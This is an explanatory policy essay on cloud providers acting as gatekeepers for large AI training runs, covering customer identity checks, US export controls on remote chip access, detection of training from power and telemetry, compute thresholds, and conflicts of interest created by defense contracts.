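# Cloud Providers as AI Safety Gatekeepers and Defense Contractors

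## Why cloud companies are asked to police AI training

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI models, comes mostly from large numbers of specialized chips in data centers. Many AI developers rent it from cloud providers, also called compute providers, instead of buying the chips themselves. A few providers that are far larger than the rest, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, are called hyperscalers. Since 2023 researchers and at least one hyperscaler have proposed that providers check who their customers are, watch for very large AI training runs, report them to the government and refuse service to customers who break the rules. A provider with those duties would be a gatekeeper, a private party that can prevent wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Since 2022 these four companies have also shared the Pentagon's main cloud contract, the Joint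 Warfighting Cloud Capability, which raises the question of whether selling to the military makes a company a worse gatekeeper.

Suppose a developer rents ten thousand AI chips from a large cloud provider and says it will train several dozen small models on them. After six weeks, usage records show that all ten thousand chips have been working in step without a break, as they would on one very large model. Suppose also that the rules require developers to notify a regulator before a run of that size, and the provider has seen no such notice. The provider could ask for an explanation, report the run or shut it off. But the developer is building the model for the Pentagon, the provider's largest government customer, and bids for the next cloud contract are due in a month. Even if nobody at the Pentagon has asked for anything, the provider might not treat this developer as it treats its other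 customers.

### Who can supply a very large training run

A training run is the continuous computation that produces an AI model from data. Its size is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs on decimal numbers. This total can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that speed reached in practice, and the running time in seconds. With round numbers for the invented case, that is 10,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 3.6 million seconds, or about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) mention 10²⁵ FLOP as a typical level at which regulatory proposals would start closer scrutiny. They also cite an estimate that the compute behind the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

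Hardware on this scale costs a great deal to build and is cheaper to run in bulk, so few companies can supply it. OpenAI developed its GPT models on a single system near Des Moines, Iowa, with more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics chips, according to Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023). Microsoft built the system for OpenAI's exclusive use, and it was among the five most powerful supercomputers in the world when it opened in 2020. By 2024, the data centers behind frontier models held tens of thousands of AI chips, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). At the time, the chips for a large training run also had to be in one place, which kept small suppliers out of the market for the largest runs.

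Some hyperscalers train their own frontier models, and some have close partnerships with developers who rent from them, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. A provider may therefore have to check its own research division or a favored partner. Heim and colleagues would apply the duties to internal use as well, so that the rules also cover companies training models on their own hardware, but this would not ensure that a company inspects itself rigorously.

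### When a private party should stand guard

The standard account of gatekeepers comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) defines "gatekeeper liability" as the liability of private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Kraakman had in mind accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, and proposals to penalize employers who hire unauthorized immigrants.

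The threat of punishment has a limited effect on AI developers because a court cannot collect more than an offender owns. In the usual economic account, deterrence depends on the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty, but a small company whose model causes billions of dollars in damage could pay for only a fraction of it. Punishment also comes after the model exists, and Microsoft pointed out in 2023 that moving a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from one country to another is trivially easy. A cloud provider can act earlier by refusing to supply the compute for training.

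Kraakman did not think this was enough to justify making private companies enforce the law. *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) sets out Kraakman's four criteria. The misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. The gatekeeper must lack sufficient reason of its own to step in, since otherwise a legal duty adds nothing. Gatekeepers must be able and willing to prevent the misconduct reliably, regardless of what wrongdoers want or where else they could take their business. Finally, legal rules must be able to induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent third parties, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become more difficult.

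Compute providers can easily estimate the FLOP used in a training run because they bill by the chip-hour and already have the data in their accounts. The hypothetical run would show up as about ten million chip-hours. Providers can also act on what they find, since they control the machines. Their weakness as gatekeepers is that a customer can switch to another provider, split its work among several so that each sees only a part, build its own data center, or go abroad. Heim and colleagues propose common reporting standards to address split workloads and adoption by many countries to address moves abroad, but no single provider can arrange either.

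Compute could also become less useful for controlling AI training. Microsoft called training compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, and expected better algorithms to make it less reliable. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept this and suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. That seems workable, but a lower threshold covers more customers and providers, which reduces the advantage of having few companies to supervise.

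Kraakman's criterion also requires that providers will prevent misconduct, not just that they can, and the experience with older gatekeepers is discouraging. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) lists the known flaws: gatekeepers may work harder at escaping liability than at preventing wrongdoing, they depend financially on the clients they monitor, and when several work on one transaction, their monitoring leaves gaps.

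Tuch examines a remedy that Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels modeled on the rules against money laundering. A gatekeeper would report its suspicions to a regulator and gain immunity in return, with no further duty under the new scheme to stop the client. The proposal is attractive because the gatekeeper must report early, before its staff become so close to the client that they acquiesce. The immunity is harder to get right. Broad immunity leaves a company that has reported with little reason to keep looking, while narrow immunity adds to the company's burden because the report becomes evidence that it knew of a warning sign. Tuch supports the proposal anyway. The designer of a similar scheme for compute must also decide whether a provider that reports the ten-thousand-chip run has done its duty or must stop the run as well.

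### From bank rules to compute rules

The proposal to give compute providers this job came partly from the industry itself. In its May 2023 paper, Microsoft proposed licenses for the operators of AI data centers and borrowed the know-your-customer (KYC) principle from banking, which requires a provider to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Microsoft also raised the possibility that operators should report to a regulator any substantial use of compute that looks like a large training run.

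That September the company's president, Brad Smith, took a broader version to a US Senate subcommittee. Smith (2023), in *Developing and deploying AI responsibly*, recommended that companies know their customers, their cloud and their content. The customer part was fairly modest: in high-risk cases, the operator of a data center might have to know who was using a powerful model that ran there. The same testimony invites Congress to consider how legislation could help strengthen national defense and security. A company can sincerely hold both views. Still, Microsoft was volunteering for a public duty while encouraging the government to make more use of AI, including for defense, and licenses tend to suit companies that can already meet the standard. (Microsoft did say that other operators, including AI developers themselves, could qualify.)

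The first detailed scheme followed in October, in Egan and Heim's (2023) *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. The paper credited Microsoft with having already proposed KYC and started from a gap in US export controls. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could rent the same chips over the internet, and US providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, which they expected to reduce American providers' market share and to be hard to enforce. They saw renting as the better control point because a provider can limit rented compute by the hour or switch it off, whereas an exported chip cannot be taken back and its new owner can combine it with others.

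Their scheme has four parts:

- The government sets a threshold in total operations, high enough to spare ordinary customers, and revises it as training methods improve.
- Providers above the threshold gather information on customers, look for fraud, keep records and report any customer that matches a high-risk profile, which the government writes.
- The Commerce Department builds the staff and expertise to run the scheme.
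- The United States seeks matching rules abroad.

Egan and Heim also wanted the government to be able to make providers deny access to "entities of concern".

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expanded the provider's proposed job from checking customers to four roles. As a *securer*, the provider protects the data center and the models inside it from theft and attack. Providers already do much of this, though Heim and colleagues judged the usual measures too weak against well-funded, persistent attackers. As a *record keeper*, it stores information on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace a model to its maker after an accident. As a *verifier*, it checks what customers tell it about their identity, the kind of work they run on the chips and the amount of compute they use. As an *enforcer*, it slows, limits or ends service to customers that break the rules. Heim and colleagues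 thought record keeping and account cut-offs were highly feasible with the tools of the time, but that checking the details of a customer's training data was impossible without seeing its code or data.

These roles require different amounts of judgment from the provider. Logging usage takes little, because the logs accumulate whoever the customer is. A verifier has to decide which customers to spot-check and whether their explanations are good enough. An enforcer can choose anything from slowing a customer's access to cutting it off completely, and it can act under its own terms of service without a government rule. Heim and colleagues also keep enforcement separate from verification, partly because a provider may need to act on intelligence from law enforcement agencies. That is sensible when the target is a criminal, but it also means that a provider may cut off a customer on evidence it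 cannot check.

Zittrain relays Kraakman's names for these different roles. A whistleblower reports misconduct, a bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, and a chaperone stays close to the client and watches. The provider Egan and Heim describe is mostly a whistleblower and a bouncer. The 2024 verifier is closer to a chaperone, which needs the most knowledge of the client and has the most opportunities to ignore misconduct.

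KYC also has supporters with more drastic aims. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom works at the campaign group PauseAI, include it in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" that would stop training runs above a set size.

### Where defense business comes in

A party has a conflict of interest when its other interests give it a reason to perform a duty badly, whether or not it does so. In the invented case, the provider has a conflict as soon as its large customer stands to gain from the suspicious run, even if its compliance staff report the run within the hour. Showing that a conflict exists is therefore much easier than showing that it has changed a decision, and a designer may want protection against it without waiting for proof that it has.

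Every provider already has the conflict of interest that Tuch describes, because it earns money from the customers it checks. Defense business adds a second conflict that the classic theory does not cover. An accountant's client is separate from the state that makes the rules, but for a hyperscaler the state is also a large client. A provider that wants to please the government may therefore be too lenient with some customers and too strict with others. This could lead to at least three distinct failures.

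In the case above, the provider might show *leniency toward a defense customer*, which may be a military or intelligence agency or a contractor working for one. It could accept a weak explanation or leave the query open until the run has finished, without doing anything as crude as deleting a log.

The government may also be lenient toward a provider it needs. Suppose a provider never looked at its logs, and the regulator finds out a year later. The provider might deserve a heavy fine or the loss of its license, but the military runs part of its daily work on that provider's machines and cannot move it quickly, so officials settle for a warning letter. This failure is the government's, and it can happen even if no defense customer broke a rule. It also gives the provider less reason to be diligent in future, because it expects a smaller penalty.

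*Excessive obedience* is the opposite problem. An official lets the provider know, without a court order or a finding of a violation, that the government would like it to drop a customer that has broken no rule. The customer might be a foreign research group or a developer that has refused military work. A provider with a contract at stake may comply anyway. The scarcity that makes providers effective gatekeepers also makes a wrongful refusal severe, because the customer may have nowhere else to go.

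Kraakman's framework takes account of harm to innocent third parties, but Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, objects that traditional gatekeeping theory focuses on the misconduct of the people being policed and pays little attention to their rights. She adds, following the legal scholar Jody Freeman, that the public-service norms that bind officials do not apply to private gatekeepers. She writes about online speech, where the rights at stake are clearer than a company's claim to rent chips, though the gap in accountability is the same. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, sees promise in using large companies as enforcers when regulators lack resources, but warns that a badly designed system would create a wide area of "unaccountable authority".

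Fixing one of these failures can also make another worse. Heavier fines for providers that miss a violation would discourage them from being lenient with defense customers, but would also give nervous providers another reason to drop any customer an official names.

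## Checking who the customer is

The KYC check comes before the provider rents out any chips, when the provider can still refuse the customer without breaking a contract or interrupting anyone's work.

Suppose a company registered in Singapore eight months ago asks to rent 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips from a data center in Malaysia, and says it will use them to train a customer-service model. A careful provider would identify the company, trace its owners, record the stated purpose, compare all the names with government lists, ask whether the customer will rent the chips to others, and repeat these checks during the contract.

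### What each step catches and misses

To identify the customer, the provider collects registration papers, an address, payment details and the names of the people who will run the account, and compares them with public registers. This keeps out stolen cards and invented names, but not a real company that someone set up only to rent chips, because such a company has real papers. The provider may still notice a mismatch, such as a firm with two directors and no staff being billed for 1,000 chips.

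Tracing ownership is harder. The provider looks for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the customer, and for the ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain. Suppose a holding company in the Cayman Islands owns 60 percent of the Singapore company, and a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of the holding company. The Shenzhen company's indirect stake is only 36 percent (60 percent of 60 percent), but it can outvote the other shareholders at both levels, so it controls the customer and is its ultimate parent. For this reason, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advised chip exporters in June to examine their customers' corporate structure and headquarters. Even a thorough search can fail, since a loan, a side contract or a friend who holds the shares can give someone control that appears in no register. A company can also move its headquarters to Singapore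 while its founders and engineers stay in Shenzhen.

The customer's stated purpose is the weakest part of the record. When the customer signs the contract, the provider has no workload to compare it with and can only judge whether it is plausible for this customer. The purpose is still worth recording, because a false statement gives the provider grounds to end the contract and gives investigators information they can use.

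Screening means comparing the names of the customer, its owners and its directors with lists such as the US Entity List, which names foreign organizations that cannot receive certain American goods without a license. Chinese and Russian names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so matching produces both misses and false alarms. A new subsidiary will not be on the list. In September 2025 the US government extended the restrictions to companies in which listed firms own half or more, so screening would have depended on tracing the customer's owners. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2025), which writes and enforces US controls on exports of commercial technology, suspended the change until November 9, 2026, with a possible extension. The more basic problem for AI safety is that governments compile these lists with smugglers, weapons makers and military suppliers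 in mind, so a developer who is merely careless with a powerful model will not be on them.

A reseller stands between the provider and the user. The provider sees one account and one set of documents, while the reseller's own customers do the computing. McQue (2026) reported in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A provider can require resellers by contract to run the same checks and hand over their customers' names, but the reseller is then checking the customers it earns its money from.

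Finally, the answers go out of date. The Singapore company might have local owners in January and be sold to a buyer from Shenzhen in March. Providers can repeat the check at fixed intervals, or whenever the owner, the paying bank or usage changes. The second method is faster, but it depends on customers reporting sales they may prefer to hide.

### Why renting was not an export

US law did not require most of this, because renting out a chip did not count as exporting it. BIS concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its export rules, and took the same position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The firm describes similar opinions on software, which held that letting foreigners use a program on an American server is not an export if they cannot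 download it, because no code leaves the country. That made sense while the concern was equipment and code crossing borders, but an AI developer mainly needs the computation, which it can get without moving the chip.

In November 2023 BIS began to require a license for sending advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Hogan Lovells, *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, 2026). More than 20 countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. The license rule closed off purchases through a foreign subsidiary, but the subsidiary could still rent chips owned by someone else.

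In January 2024, the Commerce Department tried to regulate the rental service itself. It proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers, and foreign resellers of their services, to run an identification program for foreign customers. Providers and resellers would have had to collect and verify names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or had substantial control over it. The rule would also have required reports on large AI training runs. The proposal stemmed from two executive orders, one from January 2021 on foreign hackers who rent American servers and one from October 2023 on AI. The department had not issued a final rule when President Trump took office in January 2025. He revoked the 2023 order on his first day but left the 2021 order in place, and the proposal stalled.

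The Biden administration took a different approach in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and added a control on the weights of some advanced models. Most countries received a quota, and small orders were exempt. The system therefore relied mainly on limiting how many chips went to each country, with customer checks as a secondary measure. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, which left companies unsure which of their older duties still applied. BIS guidance confirmed only in May 2026 that the headquarters test did. The same guidance allowed data centers that had received chips without a required license to keep using them until further notice.

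KYC had by then entered US export law through individual licenses. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) opened a way to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China on several conditions, including that the final recipient run "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The seller must give BIS a description of those procedures and a list of intended remote users in certain countries, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The recipient is typically a Chinese company, so the US government is relying on a Chinese gatekeeper to keep Chinese military users off the chips. BIS can review the written procedures before the sale, but it will have difficulty checking afterwards whether the buyer follows them.

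Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Commerce Department control remote access to chips as it controls their shipment. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed in the Senate, and another in January 2026, which then went to the Senate. The bill would not itself require providers to check their customers, so any such duty would have to come from later regulations.

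### The rule of November 2026

Under the 2018 law, BIS issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) as an interim final rule, which is binding before the public comments on it. It took effect on November 19. The rule contains an end-use control, an export restriction that depends on what an item will be used for. The control covers exporting advanced chips, re-exporting them from one foreign country to another, and transferring them within a foreign country. Anyone doing so needs a license if they have "knowledge" that the chips will be used in a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS will decide license applications case by case.

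This test applies wherever the data center is, as long as the chips cross a border or change use abroad. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, described the restricted data centers as being in the embargoed countries, but under the BIS text the restriction depends on where the customer has its headquarters. A data center in Norway would need a license to serve the Shenzhen company.

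But the control doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data center in Virginia is not an export, and BIS says the purpose is to control computing power in foreign data centers. If that reading is right, the control doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The 2024 proposal would have covered that case, and the Remote Access Security Act would let the department close the gap.

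The export regulations define "knowledge" to include both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable. The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or deliberate avoidance of them, so a chip seller cannot protect itself by declining to ask about the data center's customers. But the standard does not make anyone liable for what a competent search would have missed, and people can disagree about how much searching is enough. BIS adds that data centers and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence on their customers", including on any direct or indirect ownership by persons in the embargoed countries. The duty to investigate is therefore wider than the license requirement. For example, a provider should find out if a Chinese investor owns 10 percent of a customer, even though that stake alone does not give the customer a Chinese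 parent.

The control also applies after delivery. If a data center first serves only European customers and later begins to supply large amounts of compute to the Shenzhen company, the owner, operator or whoever else makes the change needs a license. This applies even if that party took no part in the original purchase, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Putting the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, because the usual exemption for products with a small American component does not apply. The duty therefore falls on the compute provider as well as on the company that sold it the chips, and the provider has to keep checking its customers because a change in who they are can trigger the need for a license.

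Data centers that already had such customers received 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license to continue the service. Otherwise they will, in the words of BIS, "face future export restrictions". BIS is threatening to withhold future shipments, presumably because it can control those more easily than chips already abroad. The threat would matter more to a growing provider than to one that plans to wind down with the chips it has.

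Commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each person, are exempt because BIS says they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception spares a large and mostly harmless business, but it depends on the customer's stated purpose, which is the hardest part for a provider to check because a recommender and a language model can run on the same chips. If the Shenzhen company says its 1,000 chips will rank videos, the provider must either believe it or look for signs of another purpose in how the chips are used.

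A second license requirement applies by destination. BIS judged that Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil present a higher-than-normal risk that chips will be passed on, so exporters now need a license to send advanced chips there. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are excluded, as long as someone reports the shipments. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes the reports as monthly, and Morrison Foerster says that the exporter or whoever transfers the chips must file them. This exclusion applies only to the five-country requirement. An American hyperscaler can bring chips into Malaysia without that license, but the end-use control still applies if it rents enough of them to the Shenzhen company.

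The same document formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. With the country quotas gone and the end-use control in force, US policy has moved from limiting how many chips each country can get toward checking who uses them, so the quality of those checks matters more.

### How many chips 12,000,000 TPP is

The rule applies when the access exceeds 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip power in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (990 × 16). Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates the Diffusion Rule's country quota of 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, which also works out to 15,800 per chip.

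At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s reach the 12,000,000 threshold, which is 95 servers with eight chips each. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second, giving it a TPP of 36,000, so about 334 of them cross the threshold. The Singapore company's order for 1,000 H100s would come to 15,800,000 TPP, so the provider needs a license if it knows about the parent in Shenzhen.

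Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* gives the Diffusion Rule's small-order exemption as 26,900,000 TPP per recipient per year, more than twice the new threshold. The comparison is rough, because the exemption counted chips shipped to a recipient in a year, while the new threshold counts the computing power that customers can access.

| Amount of compute | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
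|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the November 2026 rule | 12,000,000 | 760 | 334 |
| Small-order exemption in the Diffusion Rule, per recipient per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 | 750 |
| The invented ten-thousand-chip run for the Pentagon | 158,000,000 | 10,000 | 4,400 |
| Country quota in the Diffusion Rule | 790,000,000 | 50,000 | 22,000 |

TPP measures the size of the machine, but a customer can do a lot of computation on a small machine given enough time. Assuming, as for the ten-thousand-chip run, that each H100 can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 40 percent of full speed, 700 chips would perform about 8.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a year without crossing the threshold. A customer that rented 10,000 chips for one week would be far above the threshold but perform only 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule can therefore cover the smaller job and miss the larger one. This matters less for the newest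 frontier models, since few developers want to wait years for a training run. The export figure cannot simply be copied into a safety scheme with a threshold in FLOP, since 750 H100s would take a little over a year to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

A provider can apply a TPP threshold on the day of the order, using the number and type of chips, without guessing how long or how efficiently the customer will run them. TPP also suits a rule that covers both training and running AI models, and BIS wants to restrict both. But fewer chips fit under a fixed threshold with each generation. The limit that allows 760 H100s would allow fewer than 100 chips with eight or nine times the processing power, and ordinary business customers would begin to reach it.

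Providers must also decide which data centers to count together. The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster explains as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. That sounds much like the normal design of a large cloud, so a hyperscaler may have to count its sites together across a whole region, or further. Without the linking provision, a provider could give the Shenzhen company 500 H100s in each of three cities and stay under the limit everywhere.

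A separate question is whether the threshold applies to each customer or to a provider's customers combined. BIS refers in its preamble to supplying "an entity" from an embargoed country, while Morrison Foerster's summary uses the plural "companies". A provider with ten unrelated Chinese customers, each with 100 H100s, is over the threshold if they are counted together and far below it if they are counted separately. The law firm lists aggregation among the points industry should consider commenting on.

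Neither reading deals with a customer that rents 700 chips from each of four unconnected providers. Each provider sees a legal order. The Shenzhen company could not easily train one model across all four, but it could train four separate models, or use all four providers to serve a finished model to users. Only someone with all four providers' records could add up the total, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted common reporting standards.

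### Objections to the rule

Comments are due by January 19, 2027, so industry's formal case is still developing, but law firms' advice already indicates some of the likely arguments. Besides the threshold and how to calculate it, Morrison Foerster highlights BIS's assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. The firm calls these assertions "significant but contestable". A provider that rented out chips in reliance on the 2009 opinion has good reason to contest any suggestion that it needed a license all along. Careful operators did have some warning, however. Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) told data centers in February, nine months before the rule, that the authorities expected risk-based due diligence from them in return for access to controlled technology.

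The research firm SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The figure combines lost sales with sales awaiting a license. It may also include rentals that the government wanted to stop, so some of the total may be the rule's intended effect rather than damage. SemiAnalysis also thinks that Chinese developers may train their models at home and run them in overseas data centers. If so, the business would shift toward running models more than it would disappear, and providers would have to judge whether customers who run finished models exceed the threshold.

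The November rule is less strict than the blanket ban that Egan and Heim opposed, because it leaves small rentals unrestricted and lets BIS license large ones. It also lacks parts of their scheme. Apart from the shipping reports in the five countries, a provider's check mainly leads to a license application or a refusal, and the end-use control includes no general requirement to report high-risk customers to the government.

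The way the government made the rule has also drawn criticism. It issued all 132 pages without prior notice or a chance to comment. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the President's committee on security policy, had written the text and directed its release. In Stan's report, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The drafting history matters to providers, even though it does not make the rule wrong. The officials who answer a provider's questions about what "knowledge" or "linked" means may not be the ones who chose those words.

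### Where defense business could affect the check

The end-use control leaves a provider little room for leniency toward an American defense customer, because every test in it concerns a link to an embargoed country. A Pentagon contractor headquartered in Virginia passes regardless of what it plans to train. That is reasonable for an export rule, but a provider could comply fully and still know nothing about the dangers of its domestic customers' work. A safety scheme would have to require providers to ask domestic customers about purpose too, and a defense customer, unlike others, could answer that its work is secret. The provider's compliance staff may have no security clearance and no way to ask further. If the contractor's business is valuable, the provider has a reason to accept "classified" as a complete answer.

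Defense business might even improve the check on foreign customers. A company that hopes to win Pentagon contracts has more to lose than other providers if newspapers report that it rented chips to a Chinese weapons laboratory, so it may trace owners further than the rule requires. The danger is that it will be too obedient and refuse customers the rule allows. A nervous provider can justify turning a customer away by citing its duty to look for any Chinese ownership, or the licenses that officials grant case by case. Suppose the Singapore company had no Chinese parent but did have a Chinese investor with 10 percent. The rule would allow the rental. A provider could still refuse and call it caution, and neither the customer nor a regulator could easily tell whether it was trying to please the government.

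The exclusion for American companies strengthens the position of the largest providers. In Malaysia, local data center operators need a license for their chips, but American hyperscalers don't. The US government has a plausible reason for this, since it can investigate and punish an American company far more easily than a Malaysian one. But the exclusion may lead customers in the five countries to rent more from American companies, including the hyperscalers, which also supply the Pentagon.

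## Detecting and reporting large training runs

Once the customer has its chips, the provider can compare what the customer said with how the machines behave, without reading the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and found that they often already collect the necessary readings, mainly to run their services better.

| What the provider observes | Why it has the data | Can a customer falsify it? |
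|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips reserved, hours of use | Billing | Almost impossible |
| Power draw, network traffic between machines | Maintenance | Yes, usually at a cost in performance |
| How busy each chip and its memory are | Tuning, at some providers | Yes, usually at a cost in performance |
| Code, training data and settings | It normally has no access | Not applicable |

Training produces a distinct pattern in a data center's power use and network traffic. Thousands of chips each process a share of the examples, exchange results so that every copy of the model changes in the same way, and then start on the next share. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the chips draw more power while they calculate and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that repeats about once a second. Inference, the use of a finished model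 to answer requests, has no such shared rhythm because requests come and go all the time. It also exchanges data steadily with the internet, whereas a training run communicates mostly within the data center.

Network traffic would be the most useful evidence in the case of the ten thousand chips. If the developer were really training several dozen small models, the machines would form several dozen groups, with heavy traffic inside each group and little between them. Training one very large model would link all the machines, but the bill would be the same in both cases.

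### How reliable the separation is

In 2024 the best evidence on detection came from academic tests in which software distinguished AI workloads across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues doubted that this was good enough. The tests mostly used workloads that the researchers had run themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and even a 5 percent error rate could result in many reports to a regulator about innocent customers.

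Newer methods detect training more accurately. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that uses nine readings Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use, sampled once a second. Over 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, the software told training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy, catching 98.9 percent of the training runs and raising a false alarm on about 3 percent of the rest. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar figure, 97 percent, for a probe that measures the power draw of a single chip.

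Even a low rate of false alarms matters when undeclared training is rare. Suppose a provider tests 1,000 large jobs, of which 20 are undeclared training runs. At Rahman and Tajdari's rates, the software would flag 19 or 20 of those runs, along with about 30 of the other 980 jobs. Most of the flagged customers would have done nothing wrong, so someone has to review each case before the provider reports it.

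Rahman and Tajdari also tested only small machines, with at most eight chips, so the accuracy for a run on tens of thousands of chips is an extrapolation, although the software recognized at least 99.6 percent of their multi-chip workloads. Customers who disguise their training can lower the accuracy considerably, usually by wasting some of the compute they pay for.

The software produces a probability, and someone must choose the threshold at which it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator to set a low threshold to avoid missing any runs, and a provider to set a high one to avoid bothering legitimate customers. Unless the rules fix the threshold, a provider can therefore miss more runs without breaking them.

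A regulator that distrusts the provider's readings could install its own power meter on the supply to the data center. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter caught at least 96 percent of openly conducted training runs with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. But they had no measurements from a real data center, and other equipment with a similar power cycle also triggers the detector. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) had already warned that power draw alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The meter's main advantage is that a provider with a reason to be lenient cannot adjust it.

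### Calculating the size of a run

After finding a run, the provider has to estimate its size:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilization

Utilization is the share of the peak speed reached in practice. With a peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each H100, 32,500 of them running for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) at 40 percent utilization would perform:

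32,500 × 7,776,000 × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 0.40 ≈ 10²⁶ FLOP

The bill would show the number of chips and the time, about 70 million chip-hours in total. The peak speed is less certain, because the same chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Heim and colleagues calculated that 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, which implies a peak of about 630 trillion operations per second. At 989 trillion, 38,000 chips would be enough. A provider that used the lower speed would estimate the 32,500-chip run at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that it was well below a limit of 10²⁶.

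Providers have similar discretion over the utilization figure. At 30 percent instead of 40, the run comes to 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider can measure how busy the chips were or assume a typical figure, and both methods are reasonable. A rule could remove the choice by prescribing a speed for each type of chip and a standard utilization, but it would produce wrong estimates for some unusual customers.

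The formula also gives the total computation the customer did with the chips. No single run can be larger than this total, and the provider needs the network and power readings to tell how much of it went into one model.

### Thresholds and the duties in force

The two best-known thresholds differ by a factor of ten. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run on the 32,500 chips would pass the European threshold after nine days and the American one after 90. The ten-thousand-chip run, at about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP after six weeks, exceeds the European threshold but would take more than nine months to reach the American one.

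The European duty is the clearest now in force, and it falls on the company that develops the model, even if that company owns no chips. The developer must notify the European Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). It can estimate the compute from its hardware use or the model's design. The notice can be due before training starts because developers reserve compute in advance and can foresee that they will meet the threshold, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2, 2026, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

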